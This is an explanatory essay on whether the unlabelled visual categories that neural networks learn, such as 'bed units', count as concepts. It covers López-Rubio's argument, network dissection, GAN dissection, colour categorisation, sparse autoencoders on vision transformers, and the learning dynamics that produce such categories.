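# Do the visual categories that neural networks learn on the way to a training goal count as concepts?

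## What is the claim, and what does it leave open?

An emergent visual category is a class of visual patterns that part of a trained neural network tracks even though no label or instruction named it. For example, suppose a network learns to sort photographs of rooms that people have labelled "bedroom" or "kitchen", and nobody has marked where the beds are. After training, one small part of the network responds strongly wherever a picture shows a bed and weakly elsewhere. Researchers have found similar parts for lamps, trees, aeroplanes and many other objects. Philosophers disagree about whether a network with a part that tracks beds has a concept of a bed or something less.

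The two-room network is an illustration, but bed units exist in real networks. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes one in a network that learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. When the researchers switched that unit off (a procedure called ablation), accuracy across all the places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%.

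In *Throwing light on black boxes* (2020), Ezequiel López-Rubio drew the general conclusion from findings of this kind that networks can acquire complex visual categories nobody taught them, and that they do so because the categories help them reach the training goal. He was answering an old complaint that neural networks are black boxes, whose workings nobody can describe in understandable terms. He did not claim that the networks acquire concepts in the full sense. How much his argument establishes depends on what goes into a network during training.

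### How a network learns to tell bedrooms from kitchens

A digital photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The network itself consists of units, also known as artificial neurons, which stand in layers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a short primer on them. Each unit adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a number, its weight, and then passes the sum through an activation function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ the output is

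a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the activation function. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. An input with a large positive weight pushes the output up, and an input with a negative weight pushes it down. The first layer works on the pixels, each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives one score for each label.

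At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training improves them with respect to some quantity, the training goal or objective, such as the share of rooms that the network names correctly. That share stays flat until a label flips from wrong to right, so in practice the procedure lowers a smoother measure of error. Suppose that a photograph with the label "bedroom" gets a score of 0.6 for "bedroom" and 0.4 for "kitchen", where the ideal would be 1 and 0. For every weight, the learning algorithm calculates how the error E would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

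new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and Zhou and colleagues found their bed unit in a network trained this way on 1.6 million photographs. The error depends on the pictures, the weights and the room labels, and it has no term for beds.

López-Rubio's argument concerns two kinds of network, both of which use convolutional layers. Each unit in a convolutional layer, also called a filter or channel, is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. This produces a map with one response for each position, so a filter that responds to a bed on the left of the picture will respond to the same bed on the right. A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes in an image and outputs a label. Its early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and its later layers to larger and more complicated patterns. The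 bed unit is in the last convolutional layer.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) works in the opposite direction, turning random numbers into a picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a GAN whose generator passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to produce a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a kitchen. Training the generator requires a second network, the discriminator, which has to tell real photographs from generated ones. The training algorithm alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more. A GAN needs no labels, only a collection of pictures in the desired style.

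### The argument in four steps

López-Rubio's reasoning, spread over several sections of his article, comes to this:

1. Training supplies no information about objects. In a CNN the labels name whole scenes, in a GAN there are no labels, and in neither case does anyone indicate which objects a scene contains or how many kinds of object there are.
2. After training, the network contains units that respond to, or help to draw, particular kinds of object such as beds, cars and trees.
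3. These units arise because the categories are "useful as intermediate steps towards the resolution of the final goal".
4. So a system can learn such categories without anyone teaching them.

Evidence for the second step comes from network dissection, a method that compares the places where a unit responds with regions that people have labeled as objects such as beds or lamps. The bed can also be used to test the third step. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) started with photographs that a scene network classified correctly. They removed one object at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the correct category's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The smallest versions of bedroom pictures that the network still classified correctly kept the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The network therefore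 relies heavily on the bed to classify a scene as a bedroom. The claim that the bed unit developed *because* beds help the network recognize bedrooms goes further than this result.

The conclusion does not need that further claim, because step 4 already follows from steps 1 and 2. If nobody taught the category and the network has it, then the network learned it without being taught. Usefulness is meant to explain why the network learned it, so someone could reject that explanation and still accept the conclusion.

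Step 1 is more open to challenge, because a network never starts from nothing. López-Rubio accepts this and lists what people provide: the scene labels, the convolution operation, the learning algorithm, the activation function, and the number and size of the layers. Convolution builds in the assumption that the same thing can appear anywhere in an image, and he grants that "the general notion of an object" comes from the designers. He calls his position a mild form of empiricism, the view that knowledge derives from experience. But he denies that anything people provide singles out beds. His best evidence is that the same architecture with the same algorithm develops a table category after training on kitchens, a bed category after bedrooms and a tree category after parks. If the design supplied the categories, they should not change with the pictures.

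That rules out the architecture as a hidden source, but it does less to rule out the labels. People who sort photographs into bedrooms and kitchens do so largely by whether there is a bed in the room, so their labels contain a good deal of information about beds even though nobody has outlined one. Bau and colleagues themselves ask whether the taxonomy of scenes might encode distinctions that a network needs in order to learn about objects. They therefore turned to the GAN, where they again found units that match kinds of object. Someone still had to collect the pictures of kitchens, but that gives the network much less help than a label on every picture.

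López-Rubio also states his conclusion more strongly than the four steps support. He writes that many natural visual categories are "universal and not arbitrary", and explains this as meaning that a system can learn them without human information about them, which is a far weaker claim. Photographs that people took of rooms that people furnished can show that a bed category is there to be found in those photographs, but not whether learners with other pictures and other goals would find it too.

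The word "emergent" raises a smaller difficulty. He uses it to mean both that the categories come from the interaction of many simple units and that nobody could have inferred them from the principles of neural computation or expected them from the training goal. The second part is hard to reconcile with step 3. If spotting beds helps so much in recognising bedrooms, someone who thought about the task might well have guessed that a bed unit would appear. The plain sense given at the start, a category that no label or instruction named, avoids this problem.

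### What a category is, and what a concept is

Machine-learning papers use the word "concept" loosely. Bau and colleagues score every unit against 1,825 concepts, by which they mean objects, parts of objects, materials and colours that a separate vision program can outline in a picture. In this sense, a unit matches the concept "bed" if its strong responses overlap with the outlines of beds.

López-Rubio distinguishes visual categories from concepts, although his introduction also refers to "emergent visual concepts". A visual category is a set of visual patterns. The bed category contains every possible picture of a bed, including beds that never existed, and has no sharp boundary because some things look only more or less like beds. A concept is a body of knowledge that a thinker uses to classify things, and a basic element of human thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares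 concepts to words on a page, which are physical items that carry meaning, and notes that one thought containing them can cause the next. Unlike a set of pictures, a concept plays this part in a person's thinking. Someone with the concept of a bed can think that the guest bed needs clean sheets, even with no bed in sight.

By López-Rubio's Definition 1, a class of possible visual stimuli is a *natural visual category* if the corresponding concept is useful to human cognition. His examples are doors, birds, beds, sky and persons. The bed category qualifies even if nobody can define a bed in words. Definition 1 requires usefulness to people, whereas step 3 concerns usefulness to the training goal, and neither guarantees the other. A network might benefit from tracking a texture that no human has a use for. López-Rubio adds that only a human can link a category to a concept, so the concept in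 Definition 1 is a human one, and the definition leaves open whether the network has a concept too.

Definition 2 concerns interpretable units, those whose strong responses match a category that people can name. The category of such a unit is the set of visual stimuli for which its output exceeds some predefined threshold. If aᵤ(x) is the response of unit u to stimulus x, and tᵤ is the threshold, then

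category of u = { x : aᵤ(x) > tᵤ }

If several categories exceed the threshold, the unit is assigned to the one that activates it most. Usually several units in a network respond to the same kind of object, each to a slightly different set of pictures. López-Rubio explains the blurred edges by noting that a typical bed activates nearly all of the units for beds, while a doubtful one activates only some.

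He leaves the threshold open. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), one of his main sources, sets it for each unit so that the unit's response exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in the test images. The 2020 work on kitchens and other scenes uses 1%. Suppose that beds fill 2% of the total area of the test images. A unit can then cover at most half of the bed area with the 1% threshold, and at most a quarter with the 0.5% threshold, however well it responds to beds. Where the set ends therefore depends on the researchers' choice of threshold as well as on the network's training.

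The definition also fits CNNs better than GANs. A generator takes no picture as input, so its units have no visual stimuli to respond to. Bau and colleagues point out that when a unit is active where lampshades appear, its activity comes before the image and helps produce it. For a generator, one has to read Definition 2 as picking out the things the network generates when the unit is active.

### What López-Rubio sets aside

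Suppose the bed unit also responds to a white sofa, and the response exceeds the threshold. Read literally, Definition 2 puts the sofa in the unit's category, so the response is not a mistake. It becomes one only when somebody compares the category with actual beds, a standard that the definition does not include.

López-Rubio says that he does not address whether the categories meet "objective criteria of correctness and intersubjective agreement", which he associates with more demanding notions of a concept. For his own purposes, he adopts a "deflated" notion from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner had also set aside concepts in the demanding sense, known as Fregean after the logician Gottlob Frege, and confined himself to what he calls subjective category representations. Freiesleben reads both philosophers as leaving open whether the categories are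 proper concepts.

Three questions remain, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the bed category exists in the network. Observers might have picked a unit that responds to beds out of hundreds of others because it happened to match a human word, or the network might recognise beds through many units at once and use this one very little. Researchers can help answer this by measuring where units respond and what fails when they are switched off.

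Even if the network has learned the category, the category's usefulness to the training goal may not explain why. A by-product of training could track beds just as reliably. It would support the explanation if the categories in a network changed with its task, and if the ones that appeared were those that helped with the task.

López-Rubio put aside the question of whether having such a category amounts to having a concept, and philosophers disagree about the answer. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023) attributes the disagreement to opposed approaches to the mind and to language, which lead some philosophers to identify concepts with representations in the head, others with abilities and others with abstract meanings. A bed unit may meet the criteria of one view but not those of another.

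## What was found inside networks trained on whole scenes?

The first evidence that networks contain categories such as "bed" came from experiments on single units between 2014 and 2018. The networks were small by current standards, and researchers have since turned to categories spread over many units. But López-Rubio's argument rests on the older experiments, and their methods determine what it means to call something a bed unit.

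### Asking people what a unit responds to

In 2014 Zhou and colleagues compared two CNNs with the same architecture. One learned from 2.4 million photographs labeled with 205 kinds of place, without any object labels, and it identified the kind of place correctly 50.0% of the time. The other learned from 1.3 million photographs labeled with 1,000 kinds of object, and it identified the kind of object correctly 57.4% of the time.

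The researchers first worked out which part of a picture each unit responded to. They took the photographs that produced the unit's strongest responses and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at a different place in every copy. If covering a patch changed the response a lot, that patch was important to the response. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, the important region averaged 72 pixels across, although the architecture allowed up to 195.

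They then showed the 60 strongest regions for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers named what the regions had in common and marked the ones that did not fit. They also classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a texture or material, a surface, a part of an object, an object or a scene. The researchers planted three pictures that clearly did not belong to catch careless answers. They kept a unit if more than 75% of its regions fitted the name, and around 60% of the units in each layer passed.

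In both networks, the early layers mostly had units for colours and simple elements, while the later layers had more for objects and scenes. Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The scene network even had more object units than the network trained on object labels. The other 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also recognised scenes by texture or by parts of things.

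They also asked why units emerged for these objects and not others. They used 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of place, in which people had outlined every object. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurred, and at 0.84 with the number of places for which it was the best single clue. Common objects that are little help in identifying the place therefore tended to get fewer units than informative ones.

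The weakness of this method is that the workers saw only the pictures that drew each unit's strongest responses. Sixty pictures of beds show that the unit responds to some beds, but not how many beds it misses or what else produces a moderate response.

### Scoring a unit against outlines

In 2017 Bau and colleagues replaced the workers' names with a measurement, network dissection. The researchers merged five existing collections of annotated pictures into one, Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. For each unit the method then goes as follows:

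1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's response at each position.
2. Find the unit's threshold, the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's map of responses to the size of the picture and mark every pixel above that level. This is the unit's active region.
4. For each category, compare the active region with the region that people outlined, and calculate a score.
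5. Count the unit as a detector for the category if the score is above 0.04. If several categories pass, use the one with the highest score.

The score in step 4 is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union, usually abbreviated IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the unit's active region in a picture, L is the outlined region for the category, and the bars mean the number of pixels. The sums run over all pictures with labels of the relevant type, such as objects. A score of 1 would mean the unit is active on every bed pixel and nowhere else.

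Suppose that over the whole collection a unit is active on 100 pixels and beds fill 1,900, with 80 pixels in common. The union is 100 + 1,900 − 80 = 1,920 pixels, so the score is 80/1,920, or about 0.042, and the unit just passes as a bed detector. 80% of the unit's activity falls on beds, but its score is low because it covers only a small part of the total bed area.

A much worse unit can get the same score. If the unit is active on 1,900 pixels and beds fill only 100, again with 80 in common, the result is still 0.042, although about 96% of the activity falls on something else. The score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a narrow but accurate unit from one that mostly responds to other things. The method also adds up pixels across pictures before dividing, so a few large beds can outweigh many small ones, and activity in a picture with no bed enlarges the union and lowers the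 score.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 pictures for each unit of a scene network, highlighting the regions that activated the unit most strongly, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They compared only units for which raters had accepted a description written by a person, which were 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For these, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Fewer network dissection labels were accepted there because Broden has too few names for the simple patterns that early units respond to.

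By this measure, networks trained on scenes had matches for more distinct categories than networks trained on objects, which agrees with the 2014 result. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, each on a batch of 256 pictures. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of object detectors. The researchers also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from a task built from the pictures themselves, such as putting scrambled pieces back in order. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. These results alone would suggest that object categories largely depend on human labels, even if the labels name only scenes.

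### Low scores and the rotation test

Freiesleben finds the story of network dissection impressive but its numbers disappointing. He objects that the researchers set the cut-off for a match at 0.04 without explaining why, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the architecture with the most matches, only a small fraction of the units pass, and they match only about a quarter of the categories in Broden. The matches are also far from one to one, since up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane". A unit can also respond in the right places without affecting the network's output, which experiments can test by switching units off.

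The figure of 0.30 is less of a problem than it looks, because the method limits how high scores can go. As in the earlier example, if beds fill 2% of the pictures, a unit with the 0.5% threshold can cover at most a quarter of the bed area, so it cannot score above 0.25. The objection to the cut-off is harder to answer. Bau and colleagues point out that a different cut-off would change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't justify calling a unit with a score of 0.05 a bed detector.

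Because the cut-off is low and the list has over a thousand categories, almost anything might match one of them. The original study of network dissection included a test of this. At any position in a picture, the 256 units of a layer give 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis for each unit. The researchers rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and then scored the new axes as if they were units.

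Two units are enough to see the effect. Let b be the response of a bed unit and l the response of a lamp unit. If one turns the axes by 45 degrees, the new responses are

(b + l)/√2 and (l − b)/√2

The first rotated axis is high for beds and lamps, and the second is high for lamps and negative for beds, so beds no longer have their own axis. The rotation loses no information, since the later layers could turn the axes back and the network would then classify every picture exactly as before.

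The rotated axes matched 80% fewer categories than the real units, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If the matches were due to the low cut-off and the long list, the rotated axes should have matched about as many as the real units. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single units are significantly easier to interpret than one would expect of arbitrary axes.

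Freiesleben mentions this result and accepts that the alignment is not random. The test rules out chance as the explanation for most of the matches, but it does not answer his complaint that the individual matches are loose. It also supports his side in one way. Since the rotated network would perform just as well, a network does not need a separate unit for beds to recognise bedrooms. Bau and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and they also saw matches fall without a loss of accuracy in a network they trained. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's responses during training, the number of matches fell considerably while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

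### Removing and inserting objects in generated pictures

A year later the same group studied generators, where an experimenter can change a unit and see the resulting picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined GANs trained to produce pictures of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, dining rooms, conference rooms or churches. Generated pictures have no human-drawn outlines of the objects in them, so a segmentation program outlined 336 kinds of object, 29 parts and 25 materials. The researchers also replaced the fixed 0.5% threshold with a separate one for each pair of unit and category, set at the level where the unit's activity was most informative about the category.

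One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, across tables that differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or their parts. One layer of the living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas. Hardly any units in the first convolutional layer matched objects, but many did in the fourth to seventh layers. From the tenth layer onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

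When people named the 512 units in one layer of a network that generates images of living rooms, they agreed on a word for 201 units but not for the other 311. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of the 201, and raters accepted 149 of those labels.

A match between a unit and tables might still be a mere correlation. To find out whether units cause objects to appear, the researchers forced a set of units U to zero and generated the picture again, then forced the same units to the high level that they normally have where the object is present. They defined the average causal effect of U on category c as

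δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units on and off, s_c is 1 where the segmentation program finds the category and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over pictures and positions. There are far too many possible sets of 20 units to try them all. Instead, the researchers gave every unit a dial between 0 and 1, used gradient descent to find the settings with the greatest effect on the category, added a penalty that favoured small sets, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings.

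Switching off 20 of the 512 units in a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen, and left the rest of the room in place. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator treats some objects as optional and others as part of what the scene is. If so, the bed should be among the hardest objects to remove from a bedroom. A simpler possible explanation is that more than 20 units contribute to a common object, as the 31 table units in the dining-room generator suggest.

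The researchers could also insert objects, but only in some places. They switched on the same 20 door units at single positions in pictures of churches. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window or some brickwork, and its size, style and orientation fitted the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. As the change passed through the later layers, it grew much larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So whether the door units produce a door depends on what the rest of the network does with the surroundings.

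The researchers also switched off 20 units that seemed to produce visual faults, such as smeared patches. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17. Since random units made so little difference, this result supports the view that the people, curtains and windows vanished because of the particular units switched off.

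Freiesleben regards this work as a strong step in the right direction, because it tests what units do as well as where they are active. It is the best of the older evidence for López-Rubio's second step, but it shows only that groups of units help to draw particular objects, which is a weaker claim than that each object has a single unit.

### Colour categories in an object network

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, a 2022 article in *eLife*, looked for a different kind of category with a method that does not single out any unit. The network, an 18-layer ResNet, had learned to name objects in photographs without being given any colour labels. The study tested whether the network nevertheless divided the range of hues into categories, as people do when they treat two shades of green as more alike than a green and a blue that are equally far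 apart.

The researchers replaced the network's output layer and left the rest unchanged. They trained the new layer to sort pictures of coloured words into, say, six classes, each drawn from a narrow band of hues. Then they tested it on every hue in the spectrum. A hue between two bands has to go to one class or another, so borders will appear in any network, with or without colour categories. If the network represents hue as a smooth range, each border should lie somewhere between two training bands and shift when the bands shift, whereas if it has categories, the borders should stay in place.

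The researchers repeated the procedure many times, shifting the bands and using four to nine classes. The borders mostly stayed in place and clustered at about seven locations. To measure this stability, the researchers compared the result with two simulations. It overlapped by 74% with a network that had learned seven colour categories directly and by 48% with one whose borders moved with the bands. The result differed significantly from both, so the network's colour categories are real but somewhat blurred. Larger versions of ResNet had borders in similar places.

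A second test took only the number of borders, seven, from the first. If a border is real, the network should learn to group two hues on the same side of it more easily than two hues on opposite sides. The researchers generated 100 random sets of seven borders, trained the network briefly on each, kept the ten sets it learned best and recombined them to make 90 new ones. The borders settled after about 40 rounds of this, and across 12 repetitions they mostly ended up where the first test had put them. The exception was the border between green and turquoise, which had also been indistinct in the first test.

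Ten people then did a similar task, matching a coloured disc to one of seven others whose hues varied from trial to trial. The borders between their colour categories also stayed in place, and the categories had a similar pattern, narrow between red and yellow and widest in the greens.

The researchers also trained the same architecture on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network also had some stable borders between colours, but they did not divide the spectrum as humans do. The architecture and photographs alone therefore do not explain the human-like colour categories, although a further analysis suggested that the distribution of colours in the photographs partly explains them. The result also shows that training on scene labels does not guarantee rich categories, since this network had to distinguish only two kinds of scene, while the 2014 network had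 to distinguish 205 kinds of place.

### Categories spread over many units

The colour study found categories by reading a whole layer at once. Most research on object categories has also moved towards reading whole layers instead of single units. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for this. A unit often responds to several unrelated things. The units are also only one of many possible sets of axes for describing the layer's activity. Finally, if every category needed its own unit, a layer could not have more categories than units.

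The alternative is to treat a category as a direction in the space of a layer's responses, meaning a weighted combination of units. Freiesleben describes one method for finding a direction from examples, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), by Been Kim and colleagues. Researchers collect pictures with and without, say, stripes, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups by the layer's responses. The direction that separates them best stands for stripes. The researchers then push the responses along that direction to see whether stripes affect the network's answer. But they have to think of the category first, and their examples can mislead them. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction meant to stand for basketballs may stand for orange instead.

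Sparse autoencoders avoid the first of these problems. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the responses of a layer as a combination of a few items from a long list, without being told what the items should be. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, it takes the layer's responses x and calculates

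f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, the b's are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector f(x) is much longer than x, and each of its entries is called a feature. Every feature has its own direction in the original space, given by a column of W_dec. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x. The second, S, penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

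A layer with two units and three categories shows how this can recover more categories than there are units. Let the directions for bed, lamp and window lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A bed produces the responses (1, 0), which measure 1 along the bed direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the bed. The same works for the lamp and the window. Someone who looked at the units one at a time would find a bed unit and a lamp unit but no window unit, because both units respond negatively to windows. If all three objects are present with equal strength, the responses cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost, so the method works only when few categories are present at once.

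Stevens and colleagues and Fel and colleagues study a different kind of network, the vision transformer. It cuts a picture into patches, represents each patch by a vector, and combines information across the vectors at each layer. Unlike a CNN, it has no built-in convolution. Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP, which learned from pictures together with text, with DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for each network.

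One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car and plane crashes, in both photographs and cartoons. When the researchers looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, they found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but in a large general collection it responded most strongly to lamps. When there are tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often fit a handful of examples.

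Stevens and colleagues conclude that text gives CLIP a knowledge of cultures that DINOv2 lacks. But failing to find a feature among one autoencoder's 24,576 is weak evidence that DINOv2 has no such feature, since another autoencoder might have divided the responses differently. It is also doubtful whether the Brazil feature counts as an emergent category. Text that accompanies pictures of Rio may well contain the word "Brazil", so the training data may have included a name for the category.

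To test whether a feature has any effect, the researchers change its value, recalculate the layer's responses and compare the network's outputs. They add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that any difference comes from the change alone. They report that altering features for a bird's markings changes the species the system names, and that suppressing "sand" or "grass" leaves the rest of a segmented scene intact. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the pictures that activate a feature most strongly can look alike even if the feature has no influence on what the network does. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and LLaVA, which combines vision with language. It reports valid and interpretable features,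 judged partly by measures developed for the purpose.

DINOv2 is the more important case for López-Rubio because it removes scene labels and convolution, two of the possible hidden sources of the categories. Fel and colleagues studied a version that represents each image patch by the responses of 768 units. They trained an autoencoder on 1.4 million pictures to describe each patch with at most eight features from a list of 32,000, about 42 times the number of units. The reconstructions captured more than 88% of the variation in the responses.

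The researchers tested what the features are useful for by adding simple classifiers on top of the network and measuring how much each feature contributed to three tasks. The 50 features most important for outlining objects all followed edges and contours. The features used for judging distance fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in fine texture. Hundreds of other features were active only in the registers, which are extra vectors that belong to no particular patch. Those that the researchers inspected tracked things like lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

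One of the three most important features for naming a rabbit was active all over the picture except on the rabbit, and it became inactive if the rabbit was removed. There were similar features for foxes and cats. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts, since the rabbit feature amounts to "there is a rabbit, but not here". Network dissection would have given this feature a score near zero for "rabbit", even though it reliably indicates whether a rabbit is present. The overlap score is based on the assumption that a feature that tracks an object is active where the object is, which is sometimes false in this network.

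Fel and colleagues also measured how far each feature was concentrated on a few units. Their features were only slightly more concentrated than random directions would be, which is far from one unit per category. This is compatible with the rotation test, which found that units in a CNN from the early 2010s match categories more often than arbitrary axes do. That can be true even if most categories are spread across many units. In a network like DINOv2, however, a search for a single "bed unit" would probably fail, even if the network tracks beds very well.

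A basic sparse autoencoder can produce two different lists of features when it is trained twice on the same network, which makes it harder to argue that the features belong to the network. Fel and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of responses that the network had produced. Another problem is that they chose the length of the list and the limit of eight in advance, so neither number comes from the network.

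Results from Fel and colleagues cast doubt on whether categories are directions at all. Many of the directions they found formed clusters, and some came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black. If categories were directions and the network packed in as many as it could, the directions should be almost at right angles to one another, to minimise interference. The code was also not entirely sparse, because three features, which marked position in the picture, were active across the entire dataset. The researchers propose, as a hypothesis with some early support, that a patch's vector is better understood as a sum of several blends, each of which places the patch somewhere among a few typical examples. A patch might be near the rabbit among animals, near brown among colours and near fluffy among textures. The category "bed" would then be a region around typical beds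 rather than a single direction.

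## Why would a training goal produce categories that nobody labelled?

Training adjusts the network only to reduce its error in labelling rooms. If the network learns a category such as "bed", it must do so through many small adjustments that each make its room labels slightly more accurate. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this can happen.

### How a bed unit grows

Suppose a network should give each photograph a score of 1 for a bedroom and −1 for a kitchen. One of its hidden units, which are the units between input and output, happens to respond very slightly to beds. Let x be 1 if the picture contains a bed and 0 if it doesn't. The unit's response is wx, and it adds vwx to the score, where w is the weight leading into the unit and v is the weight leading out. Both happen to start at 0.1. If y is the correct score and the other units contribute nothing yet, the error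 is

E = ½(y − vwx)²

and gradient descent changes the two weights by

change in w = η(y − vwx) · v · x

change in v = η(y − vwx) · w · x

For a bedroom, y and x are both 1. The unit at first adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score, which is 0.99 too low. With a step size η of 0.5, both weights rise by about 0.05. Over the next few bedrooms, the unit's contribution goes from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.71 and 0.93. The growth speeds up because each weight changes in proportion to the other. As the unit responds more strongly to beds, the output comes to depend on it faster, which in turn makes the response grow faster. The growth stops when there is no error left.

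Chance determines which unit this happens to. If v had started at −0.1, the unit would have counted as evidence for a kitchen, and training on the first bedroom image would have lowered w and weakened the unit's response to beds.

In a real network, no single input indicates whether there is a bed. The unit receives responses to edges, textures and shapes from the layer before it, each with its own weight, and training adjusts all the weights by the same rule. Pillows and headboards are common in bedrooms and rare in kitchens, so the weights for the patterns they produce keep rising. A patch of floor appears in both kinds of room, so the increases in its weight from bedrooms and the decreases from kitchens roughly cancel. Over many pictures, the unit comes to respond to the combination of patterns that beds have and kitchens lack.

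A bed also helps to identify more than one kind of room. Suppose bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels all contain beds, and it takes 100 weights to recognise a bed from the responses of the previous layer. Three separate bed detectors would need 300 weights, while one shared detector would need 103, including one weight to connect it to each of the three labels. In general, if a detector takes n weights and there are k labels, separate detectors need kn weights and a shared detector needs n + k.

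The error formula does not depend on the number of weights, so needing fewer of them does not by itself lead gradient descent to produce a shared detector. But a shared detector also learns from more pictures. With 5,000 photographs of each of three kinds of room, all 15,000 adjust a shared detector, while only 5,000 adjust each separate one. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, gives the example of a network that classifies animals, which can use fur and paws for both cats and dogs, whereas horns help it only with cows. The results of Bau and colleagues fit this explanation. In their scene network, the units that best matched a nameable category mattered for many kinds of scene, and units that mattered for one kind or none were harder to interpret.

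### Which distinctions come first

The idea that hidden units pick up unlabelled categories goes back to 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method for calculating how the error depends on the weights in every layer. One of their networks learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship such as "father", it had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed who was English or who belonged to which generation. After training, some hidden units separated the English from the Italians, and others separated generations or branches of the family.

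That experiment showed that such categories can arise, but not which ones will, or when. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked this out for a very simple network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network has two layers of weights and no activation function, so its output is W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are tables of weights. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output should list the item's properties, such as being able to fly. A single layer of weights could produce the same outputs, but it would learn them differently.

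The theory starts from the correlations between items and properties in the training data. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into separate distinctions, such as animals against plants or birds against fish. Each distinction has a strength s, which is larger the more of the data it accounts for. If a(t) is how much of a distinction the network has learned by time t, then

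a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the small value at the start and τ is a constant that depends on the step size and the number of examples. This is an S-shaped curve like the one in the bed example, and for the same reason, since two layers of weights strengthen each other. If a₀ is a very small number ε, the time needed to learn the distinction almost completely is

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

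so stronger distinctions come first.

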